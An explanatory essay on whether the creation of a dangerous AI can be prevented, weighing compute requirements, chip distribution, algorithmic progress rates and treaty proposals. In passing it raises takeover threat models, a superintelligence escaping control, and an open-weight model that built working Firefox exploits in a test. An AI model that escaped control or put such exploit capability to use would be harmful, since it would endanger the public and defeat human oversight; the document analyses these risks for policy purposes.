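# Can the creation of a dangerous AI be prevented, given how accessible AI development is?

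## What does the claim that AI cannot be stopped say?

Proposals to prevent the creation of a dangerous AI range from export controls on computer chips to a worldwide treaty against the most capable systems. A common objection to all of them is that AI development is too accessible to stop. Companies sell the chips in many countries, researchers publish their methods, and anyone with an internet connection can download trained models. A ban would therefore stop only those who chose to obey it, unless building a dangerous AI turned out to be far harder than experts expect, or governments made it so.

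A dangerous AI here means a system that could cause catastrophic harm itself, that someone could modify to do so, or that could substantially help to build another that would. Campaigners worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Many writers instead discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, and some of them expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short.

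In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026), who heads the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments in September to act at once instead of waiting for another warning shot. In October Jeremie Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government, gave Liron Shapira an interview titled *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. Harris said a treaty was a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it and nobody yet has the technology to check with confidence whether China complies. The claim that AI cannot be stopped goes further, implying that even willing governments with good instruments would fail because too many people could build a dangerous AI.

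### Training, weights and computing power

Training produces a model from data and computing power. For example, engineers train the model that suggests words on a phone keyboard on many sentences, adjusting it whenever it guesses the next word wrongly. Inference means running a trained model, as happens each time someone asks a chatbot for a recipe. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy, run and modify the model. If the developer lets anyone download the weights, the model is an open-weight model.

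Compute is the computing power used for training or inference. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding two numbers. The Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, performs about 10^15 of these operations a second at 16-bit precision. A person doing one addition a second would need about 32 million years to do what the chip does in one second. Because data centres contain chips of different speeds, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Two chips that are each half as fast as an H100 count as one H100-equivalent.

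Much of the argument depends on the difference between training a model and running one. An ordinary laptop can run a small open-weight model. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time, takes far more computing power. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the requirement at more than 100,000 specialised chips running for months, each drawing about as much electricity as an average American home.

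### The argument and the policies against it

Written out, the claim has four premises and a conclusion, and a different kind of policy attacks each premise.

1. The hardware needed to build a dangerous AI is widespread. Controls on the making, sale and use of AI chips attack this premise.
2. The methods are public. Limits on publication, bans on certain research and the protection of weights against theft attack this one.
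3. Both get cheaper. Chips improve, and algorithmic progress (improvement in methods and data) lowers the compute needed for a given capability, so weaker builders become able to do what only the strongest could do before. A halt to chip and algorithm research attacks this premise; so does a training threshold, a legal limit on the FLOP in a training run, if regulators lower it as methods improve.
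4. One builder anywhere is enough. Defences that could contain a dangerous system after someone had built it attack this premise. Treaties, inspections and threats of force accept it, and try to make sure that there is no such builder.
5. So no ban can hold.

The conclusion does not quite follow. The premises show that somebody will be able to build a dangerous AI, but not that anybody able to do it will want to, or that they could finish before others noticed and stopped them. Anyone who defends the claim has to add those two premises, and most of the serious disagreement is about them.

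Whether the premises hold also depends on which chips, builders and AI systems they refer to. Gaming chips are widespread, but clusters of 100,000 specialised chips are far less so. Borretti observes in *On Inevitability* that the same few companies push the frontier forward, with a pool of people so small that they keep moving from one company to the next, and asks: "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" Whether one builder is enough to cause a catastrophe depends on what they build. A superintelligence that escapes control could plausibly cause one alone, whereas a model that makes hackers somewhat more effective might do damage that other people could contain with their own models.

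### Who has held it, and in what form

*What if we just didn't build AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes circles in which people take it for granted that AGI will arrive. The philosophical ancestor of that attitude is the technological completion conjecture from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2022) quotes the conjecture in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. It says that if efforts at scientific and technological development do not effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture sets no date, so a delay of a century would not contradict it, and it leaves open whether the efforts could cease. Bostrom also described the common complaint that cutting research funds is futile because somebody, somewhere, will carry on, but Grace reads him as rejecting it.

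A stronger thesis adds a motive. *Why stopping the development of AGI is hard but doable* quotes Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who call this thesis military-economic adaptationism. On this view, competition between states and firms selects for technologies that give a strategic advantage, so somebody will almost certainly build them. This partly explains why someone able to build a dangerous AI would want to, provided they expect to keep the advantage.

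Yudkowsky (2022) argued in *AGI Ruin* that people cannot just "decide not to build AGI", because GPUs (the chips developers use to train AI) are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He predicted that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too. If all the powerful developers refrained, weaker ones would still become able to do it later, with a smaller share of the world's computing power. Yudkowsky allowed one exception, which people who repeat the argument tend to omit. Restraint would do more than delay the danger if progress in hardware and software both stopped completely across the whole Earth.

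Yudkowsky concluded from this that building a weak and harmless system doesn't solve the problem, since somebody else will build a strong one afterwards. He thought the first developer with a controllable AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building one. His example, which he said he did not advocate, was burning all GPUs. So in 2022 he already thought prevention was physically possible, but he doubted that anyone could achieve it without an AGI.

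A year later, in a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for militaries. He wanted states to track every GPU sold and be ready to bomb a rogue data centre. He also proposed a ceiling on training compute that would come down over the years as algorithms became more efficient, which directly addresses the premise about falling costs. *The Problem*, by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky (2025), argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe. The book's website is more confident, in *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*: "It's not impossible to stop. It might not even be all that hard." Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien were still recruiting for the campaign in September 2026, in *If Anyone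 Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*.

Yudkowsky's account of why AI gets harder to stop has barely changed, though his position may look like a reversal. He and Soares still expect AI development to need fewer and fewer chips as algorithms improve, and they warn that stopping "gets harder every month". His 2023 demands were meant to meet the condition he stated in 2022. He has changed his estimate of what governments might do if their leaders came to believe that the danger was real.

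*Is it possible to prevent AGI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is a good example of the popular form of the claim. It starts with an experiment readers can repeat, running a language model on almost any computer from the past decade with 4 GiB of memory. In most conversations, the model seems at least as smart as a ten-year-old. The post then gives estimates of the hardware AGI would need. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought one gaming graphics card and 16 GiB of memory would probably be enough, and Yudkowsky named a home computer from 1995. If they are right, people already have the hardware at home, and only the knowledge is left to restrict, which is even harder. The post concludes that stopping AGI is "near impossible" and that stopping superintelligence in the near term would be the hardest thing humans have ever done.

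The experiment supports a weaker claim, that inference takes little computing power. The writer concedes in a postscript that low-end personal computers cannot train such a model at all, and that high-end ones would probably need about a decade to train even a smaller one. The estimates for AGI concern programs that nobody has written. However, if one well-equipped developer trained a dangerous model and its weights became public, thousands of people who could never have built it could run it, because inference takes so much less computing power than training.

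### Two ways of being harder than expected

The proviso that building a dangerous AI may prove, or may become, far harder than experts expect covers two separate possibilities. The first is that the difficulty is intrinsic. Present methods may stall, the compute required may exceed what anyone can assemble (estimates differ enormously), or the project may need an idea that nobody has had yet. Nobody chooses this kind of difficulty, and a government cannot count on it until someone discovers it. It also may not last, because algorithmic progress reduces it.

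On the other reading, the difficulty comes from policy. A state that restricts chips, outlaws certain research and inspects data centres makes a dangerous AI harder to build, even if building one would otherwise be easy. But preventing something is largely a matter of making it harder to do, so "nobody can prevent it unless policy makes it harder" means almost the same as "nobody can prevent it unless somebody prevents it". The claim is informative only if whoever makes it specifies how much harder building would have to become, for whom and for how long, and gives a reason to think governments could not achieve that.

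The two kinds of difficulty also depend on each other. A builder who needs 100,000 chips also needs a building, a power supply and a supplier, all of which inspectors can look for, while one who needed only a single gaming card would leave almost nothing to find. Advocates of a ban accept this. *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* (2026), an article in the magazine Persuasion, says that monitoring is possible because the industrial process is so large. It grants that within a few years the resources required could shrink until monitoring no longer works, and that even terrorists might eventually build superintelligence. The two camps therefore largely agree about falling costs but disagree about whether it is already too late to prevent development.

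### Delay or permanence, companies or everyone

People who ask whether AI "can be stopped" may have any of four goals in mind: delaying the first dangerous AI, preventing one permanently, stopping the leading companies, or stopping everyone. An objection that rules out one of these goals may not rule out the others.

Stopping the leading companies is the easiest option, since they are few and everybody knows where they are, but that alone would only delay a dangerous AI. In another passage that Grace quotes, Yudkowsky supposed that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. How long the delay lasts depends on how far behind the other developers are and how much they rely on what the leaders publish and release.

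People disagree about whether delay is worthwhile. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development in September 2026, Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. That is true if nothing else changes in the meantime. But Grace notes that safety research could continue, relations between states could shift, and the public could change its mind quickly, as it did in February 2020. She adds that a one-year delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, of which only a small fraction has to be used well.

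Lasting prevention requires stopping everyone, because as costs fall, any exempt country or firm will eventually be able to build a dangerous AI. Few advocates insist on a permanent halt, however. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough", a figure they take from how long the world has lived with nuclear weapons. A bill that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026 would both ban superintelligence in the UK and oblige the government to lead efforts towards a worldwide agreement.

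### Grace's reply to inevitability

Grace's December 2022 essay replies at length to the view that slowing AI is futile. She thinks people probably will not hold off AGI forever, but she disputes the inference that delaying it is therefore not worth trying. She tentatively suggests that people who infer this treat every nonzero force as unlimited, so that "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". Delays and incentives are limited, though, and someone has to estimate their size.

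Grace also denies that technology follows a fixed path. Most possible machines never get built because nobody wants them, and people have also held back valuable technologies out of caution or distaste. Matthijs Maas, who studies such cases, thinks historians probably undercount them. If a superintelligence would very likely kill its maker along with everyone else, Grace argues, nobody has a reason to build it. Coordination may then need little more than accurate information, just as people everywhere avoid eating sand without a treaty.

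Grace uses a simple game to answer the objection that a rival will build dangerous AI anyway. Two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds gives up one unit. If nothing goes wrong, a lone builder takes ten units from the other player. If the AI destroys everything, each player loses ten. The expected payoffs depend on the chance of destruction.

| Chance of destruction | Build alone | Stay out while the rival builds | Both build | Both stay out |
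|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | −10 | −6 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −10 | −11 | 0 |

If building the AI carries no risk of destruction, this is an ordinary arms race, and each player does better by building, regardless of what the other does. If destruction is certain, each does better by not building, even if the other builds. At a 50 per cent risk, each does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint is stable if each side can trust the other to keep to it. Under the same payoffs, a player should always build if the risk is below 45 per cent and never build if it is above 90 per cent. Grace says she made up the payoffs. She uses them to argue that "they will build it anyway" doesn't settle whether to build until someone has quantified the danger.

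The weakness of this reply is that each player acts on his own estimate of the risk, and people's estimates differ widely. A commenter on *Why stopping the development of AGI is hard but doable* argued that even a 1 per cent chance of vast benefits would keep most of the population from siding with those who want to slow AI down, even if they thought the risk high. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a coalition of frightened great powers could deter a leader who disagreed. That may work against a handful of states, but it gets harder as the number of possible builders grows. If each independently has a 1 per cent chance of going ahead in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 5 per cent with five builders and 63 per cent with a hundred. The number of possible builders depends mainly on how much compute a dangerous AI takes.

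## How much computing power would a dangerous AI need?

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI would need, but analysts have fairly good estimates for some existing models. The largest training run with a published estimate produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that the run used about 5×10^26 FLOP, roughly 24 times its figure for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. It also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours (one H100 chip running for one hour is one H100-hour), cost about $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, as much as 31 average wind turbines generate in a year. These estimates rely on public statements by xAI that are often vague, and Epoch AI considers the figures significantly uncertain.

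Many developers don't disclose how much compute they use to train their models, so analysts have to estimate it from the models' test scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In its survey of mid-2025, it found 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, only two of which exceeded 10^26, and it described its estimate for one of those two, Claude Opus 4, as speculative.

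Very little is known about how much compute the closed models of 2026 took. Epoch AI says in a footnote to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data on such models after early 2025. Anthropic has since said that most of its frontier models took no more than 10^26 FLOP and that many took considerably less, according to a forum post by backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" does not mean all, so Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more. Even so, some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 apparently took a fifth of Grok 4's compute or less.

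### From FLOP to chips

In a large training run, an H100 spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. If it achieves 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak of 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 3.5×10^21 operations in 100 days, so a run of 5×10^26 FLOP takes about 145,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's figure of 246 million H100-hours would mean about 102,500 chips for 100 days, which would have had to sustain about 56 per cent of their peak. A developer that trained for a year would need about 40,000 chips at 40 per cent.

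According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 145,000 H100s would cost about $4.5 billion, excluding the building and power supply. Renting is cheaper for a single training run. It would cost about $700 million at $2 per H100-hour, which is near the middle of the range Epoch used for Grok 4.

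The final training run is also only part of the computing power a pioneer uses. In a note to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI cites its earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A follower who can copy published methods can skip many of those experiments, so the compute used in the final run is a better guide to what followers need than to what pioneers need.

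The leading developers all have far more than 145,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 run from 615,000 at SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, to 1.74 million at OpenAI, with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta in between. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Google owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, and that five American companies (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent between them. The cloud company CoreWeave probably owns more than xAI did at the end of 2025, Epoch AI thinks. Counting owners and renters together, about nine American companies could therefore have repeated the Grok 4 run at the start of 2026, and several could have done it many times over. (Epoch compares chips by their 8-bit speed, so its totals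 don't translate exactly into the 16-bit arithmetic above.)

Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent of the total, or about a million H100-equivalents. A report that Epoch lists in *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers added between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Together, China's chips could support about eleven training runs on the scale of Grok 4 at once, but Epoch has not estimated how they are divided among companies.

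Few states other than the United States and China have much AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of it has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China and 18 per cent elsewhere. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the UK, Germany and Japan, which are traditionally strong in supercomputing, as marginal in AI supercomputers. Many governments have announced "sovereign AI" programmes to build their countries' own AI capacity, but companies rather than states appear to own most of the chips involved. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the ten biggest spenders account for about 90 per cent of disclosed investment, and the total for any other country rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. At 2025 prices, $300 million buys fewer than 10,000 H100 chips.

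That could change if the announced projects go ahead. The *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from Air Street Press, an investor's newsletter, lists up to 600,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for Saudi Arabia and 260,000 chips of the same generation for South Korea. Each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so either project would provide ample computing power. But operators had switched on just under 5 per cent of all the planned installations of this generation that the newsletter tracks.

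Someone trying to build a dangerous AI does not need to own chips or live near them, because cloud companies rent them to anyone who can pay. Epoch estimates in its newsletter that the world's operational AI chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to very roughly 12 to 16 million H100s, and that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of that capacity. Smaller AI companies, advertising systems and research laboratories used the rest, much of it rented from cloud companies.

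### Why the figure for a dangerous AI is unknown

How much computing power a dangerous AI needs depends first on the danger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Such attacks are far from catastrophic, and a superintelligence would presumably take much more compute than GLM 5.3 did. A system that could substantially help to build a superintelligence would take an amount somewhere in between, and may be the first to matter.

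The computing power needed also depends on the training method, since 10^25 FLOP produces a much better model in 2026 than it did in 2023. Nobody can find the threshold by experiment without risking the creation of a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues, who want a treaty limiting the size of training runs, say nobody knows what scale would be particularly dangerous. They therefore propose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the computation used to train several models that people already use. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that individuals should be allowed perhaps eight unmonitored H100s, and argue that humanity shouldn't try to learn exactly how large a data centre can get before it becomes risky.

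Those are decisions about how cautious to be. People have tried to estimate the requirement itself in three ways, and their answers differ by more than twenty orders of magnitude.

### Extrapolating from frontier models

The most direct method is to start with the computing power used to train the best current models and estimate how much more a dangerous AI would need. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Nesov's working assumption is that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models of 2026, took about 3×10^26 FLOP to train. If a dangerous AI requires one or two more fivefold increases, it would take between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP.

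This method has the advantage of starting from systems that exist, but compute has turned out to be a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI recently published the prediction errors of its models after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had about the same error, though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is much more capable. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length before they answer. Extrapolating from frontier models to a dangerous one requires predicting which capabilities will appear at which level of error, and Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted this.

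The estimate may also be too high because it assumes that existing models are not yet dangerous and that the builder will use the methods of 2026. If Anthropic can push the frontier forward with less than 10^26 FLOP, the next dangerous step might also take less compute than the last one. backslashN concludes that computing clusters outside any monitoring scheme may soon be big enough, or may already be. Nesov replies that this depends on when the more dangerous capabilities appear. He guesses that improvements in pretraining during 2026 were worth about a threefold increase in compute, in which case a model as good as Fable 5.0 would still need 10^26 FLOP.

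### Comparing with the brain

The human brain is the one system known to have general intelligence, so its computing power gives another way to estimate how much a dangerous AI would need. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) uses several methods to estimate the brain's computing power. One multiplies the number of synapses by how often signals cross them and by the number of operations needed to imitate each crossing. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, with a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17. By his central figure, a single H100 chip matches the brain's computing power.

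Ajeya Cotra (2020) used Carlsmith's work on running a brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, tried to forecast when AI would transform the world. Of her several estimates, the lowest is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or about 30 years, that comes to 10^24 FLOP. The highest also counts the evolution of the brain's design, and includes the computation in all the nervous systems involved, which Cotra put at about 10^41 FLOP. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which are based on how much data a brain-sized neural network would need if it learned as inefficiently as the networks of 2020.

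How hard it would be to prevent a dangerous AI depends heavily on how much computing power it would need. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 290 H100s for 100 days. All 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, running for a year at 40 per cent of peak, would perform about 2.5×10^29 FLOP. If a dangerous AI needed much more than that, nobody could build one for many years, even without a treaty.

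Later revisions have mostly lowered the estimates. In 2020, Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. Tom Davidson's best guess in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) was still about 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of the time, which would take the world's 2025 chips four million years. Models trained with around 10^26 FLOP have improved rapidly, which makes such high figures harder to believe but doesn't rule them out for superintelligence.

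Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that brains and computers use their resources so differently that the biological numbers are almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive. This is a strong objection to treating any of them as a forecast, but the lifetime figure is still somewhat informative. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much compute as a human upbringing, on Carlsmith's central estimate, yet GPT-4 was a worse scientist than many people. Either the brain starts with a great deal of useful structure from evolution, or there are much better ways of learning than the ones developers use. If the second is true, the computing power needed for a dangerous AI could fall a long way.

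### The home computer

Byrnes, who estimates that one gaming card would be enough, and Yudkowsky, who estimates a home computer from 1995, think estimates based on the brain are far too high. Byrnes compares simulating the brain's neurons to get intelligence with simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator to multiply two numbers. A programmer who understands multiplication can write a program that multiplies directly, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Similarly, someone who understood what the brain's circuits do could write a program that does it directly.

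A gaming card of the kind Byrnes has in mind could perform at most about 10^22 operations in a year, about 50,000 times fewer than the Grok 4 run used. A home computer from 1995 performed around a hundred million operations a second, ten million times fewer than one H100.

Programmers have had computers capable of running such a program, if it exists, since 1995 and have not found it, while most of the field's progress has come from people using more and more chips. That is good evidence that the program is hard to find, but only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Finding it might also take a lot of compute even if running it did not, because researchers choose between algorithms by testing them at scale. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that people could get around this, even under a ban on new language models, by studying the inner workings of old ones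 and using what they learn to develop more efficient algorithms. This is why they want to ban research as well as large data centres.

### Are the experts too pessimistic or too optimistic?

Some prominent researchers think current methods will never produce human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to it (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, in the French magazine Alliancy, 2026). He argues that a system trained mainly on text does not learn how the physical world behaves and cannot plan well in it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks fail on problems too unlike their training data, and in September 2026 he disputed that OpenAI's newest model was AGI. If they are right, even a hundred times more compute will not produce a superintelligence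 without a new idea.

This would allow more time, but the new method might not need many chips. LeCun's favourite examples of better learners are animals and children, which learn from far less data than language models do. If someone published a way to make AI learn as they do, the computing power needed could immediately fall sharply.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with a strong forecasting record, also found many who expect a long wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming AGI does arrive, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for the forecasters. However, the institute's definition requires an AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a system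 could be dangerous long before it met that standard.

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the same institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. Others have since underestimated it too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's range is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic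 redacted much of the evidence.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has been more accurate. Mowshowitz reads METR's finding as implying that AI research sped up several months earlier than in the group's scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers thought extravagant in 2025. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of task AI can complete is doubling every four to four and a half months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

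Recent evidence favors the forecasters who expected fast progress, although a few years of it do not show that the trend will continue all the way to superintelligence. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also do not estimate how much compute it will take. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 should also expect there to be far more chips by then, owned by far more people. A late arrival helps those who want to prevent a dangerous AI only if they use the time to stop the hardware from spreading.

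### How many could build one

The table repeats the earlier calculation for a range of possible requirements, again assuming 100 days at 40 per cent of peak performance and $2 per H100-hour.

| Training compute required (FLOP) | H100-equivalents | Rent for the final run | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | $1.4 billion | About nine American companies; China, if its companies pooled their chips |
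| 10^26 | 29,000 | $140 million | Probably a few dozen companies and states |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | $14 million | Hundreds of companies and most states |
| 10^24 | 290 | $1.4 million | Thousands of organisations |
| 10^23 | 29 | $140,000 | Tens of thousands of organisations, and many individuals |

The numbers of builders for 10^26 FLOP and below are rough guesses based on cost, and they leave out skill, which not everyone with $14 million can hire. The number of developers that have already trained models at a given scale provides a lower limit. By mid-2025, twelve developers in four countries (the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia) had trained a model with at least 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's list. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, and projected that about 30 notable models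 would pass 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The number of builders in the second row is growing. For example, the French company Mistral recently switched on a cluster of 13,800 GB300 chips, equal to about 34,000 H100s, which is enough for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

The top and bottom rows of the table present different kinds of problem. Governments could negotiate with nine companies and a few states, or inspect them. But with a thousand independent builders, it is almost certain that somebody will go ahead, even if each has only the 1 per cent yearly chance of doing so assumed earlier. At 10^23 FLOP, a builder needs four ordinary servers with eight H100s each, or a single server if they are willing to take a year.

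## How fast is such a model getting easier to build?

Algorithmic progress largely determines how soon hundreds of companies could build a model that only nine can build today. Researchers express this progress as the factor by which the computing power needed for a given model falls each year. At a factor of 3, a model that takes 3,000 chips today would take 1,000 next year and about 110 in three years. Most central estimates lie between 3 and 60, though one for very small models is only 1.6. Depending on the factor, a limit on computing power would hold for anywhere from a couple of years to almost twenty.

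### Inferring the rate from old models

Measuring the factor directly would require training models with old and new methods side by side at full size, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars per run. Researchers instead collect records of existing models and infer how much compute it took to reach each level of ability at each date.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They took 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked at how well each predicted text in standard collections, such as a set of Wikipedia articles. A common formula relates a model's prediction error to its size and its training data:

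error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Ho and his colleagues also assumed that better methods make each weight and each word of text count for more every year, by a constant percentage. The rates that best fit the records imply that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95 per cent range is 5 to 14 months, or factors of 5.3 to 1.8 a year.

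This estimate covers only pretraining and assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, the first author, now calls that assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, and researchers can't separate the two advantages using the records alone. Ho accepts researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the one Ho published.

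Prediction error also misses a lot of what recent models can do, as the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5.2 showed. Benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, come closer to measuring usefulness, but models soon get nearly full marks on each one, so no single benchmark can track progress for many years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability, and more on easier ones. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, the scores determine both the capabilities and the difficulties.

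They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k from families of models that Meta had trained at several sizes with the same recipe, and got 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. That is worth as much as multiplying the compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

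The weak point is k, which is based on twelve models from three families. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and using the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20. Including statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1 and 50.

Epoch AI also makes a cruder comparison that doesn't need k. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. Comparing OpenAI's models this way gives a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

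### Catching up with the leaders

Repeating what the leading developers did a year ago is easier than doing it first. Followers know it is possible, can often read how it was done, and can use distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The amount of compute they need therefore probably falls faster than methods improve at the frontier.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability is falling. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on a combined index of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year, or about 60 in an average that gave more weight to the levels with more data. Scher works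 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, and is the lead author of the treaty proposal with the 10^24 FLOP ceiling.

The individual slopes ranged from about 2 to 30,000 a year, which shows how unreliable the method is. A line through two or three models can be far too steep if the first one used compute inefficiently. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, progress would be a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, a year. Scher's own estimate was more modest than his title. He expected a factor of 20 over the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

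A critic in the comments suspected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama model, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44. Other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, so scores may rise faster than ability. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to inference. Still, the critic agreed that a figure of 3 was too low for catching up.

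Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months before it, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed falls by a factor of roughly 40 a year. Progress looks slower when measured by prices. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the cost of running a model at a given benchmark level falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, better algorithms account for a factor of only about 3 a year. But the cost of running a model can fall at a different rate from the cost of training one.

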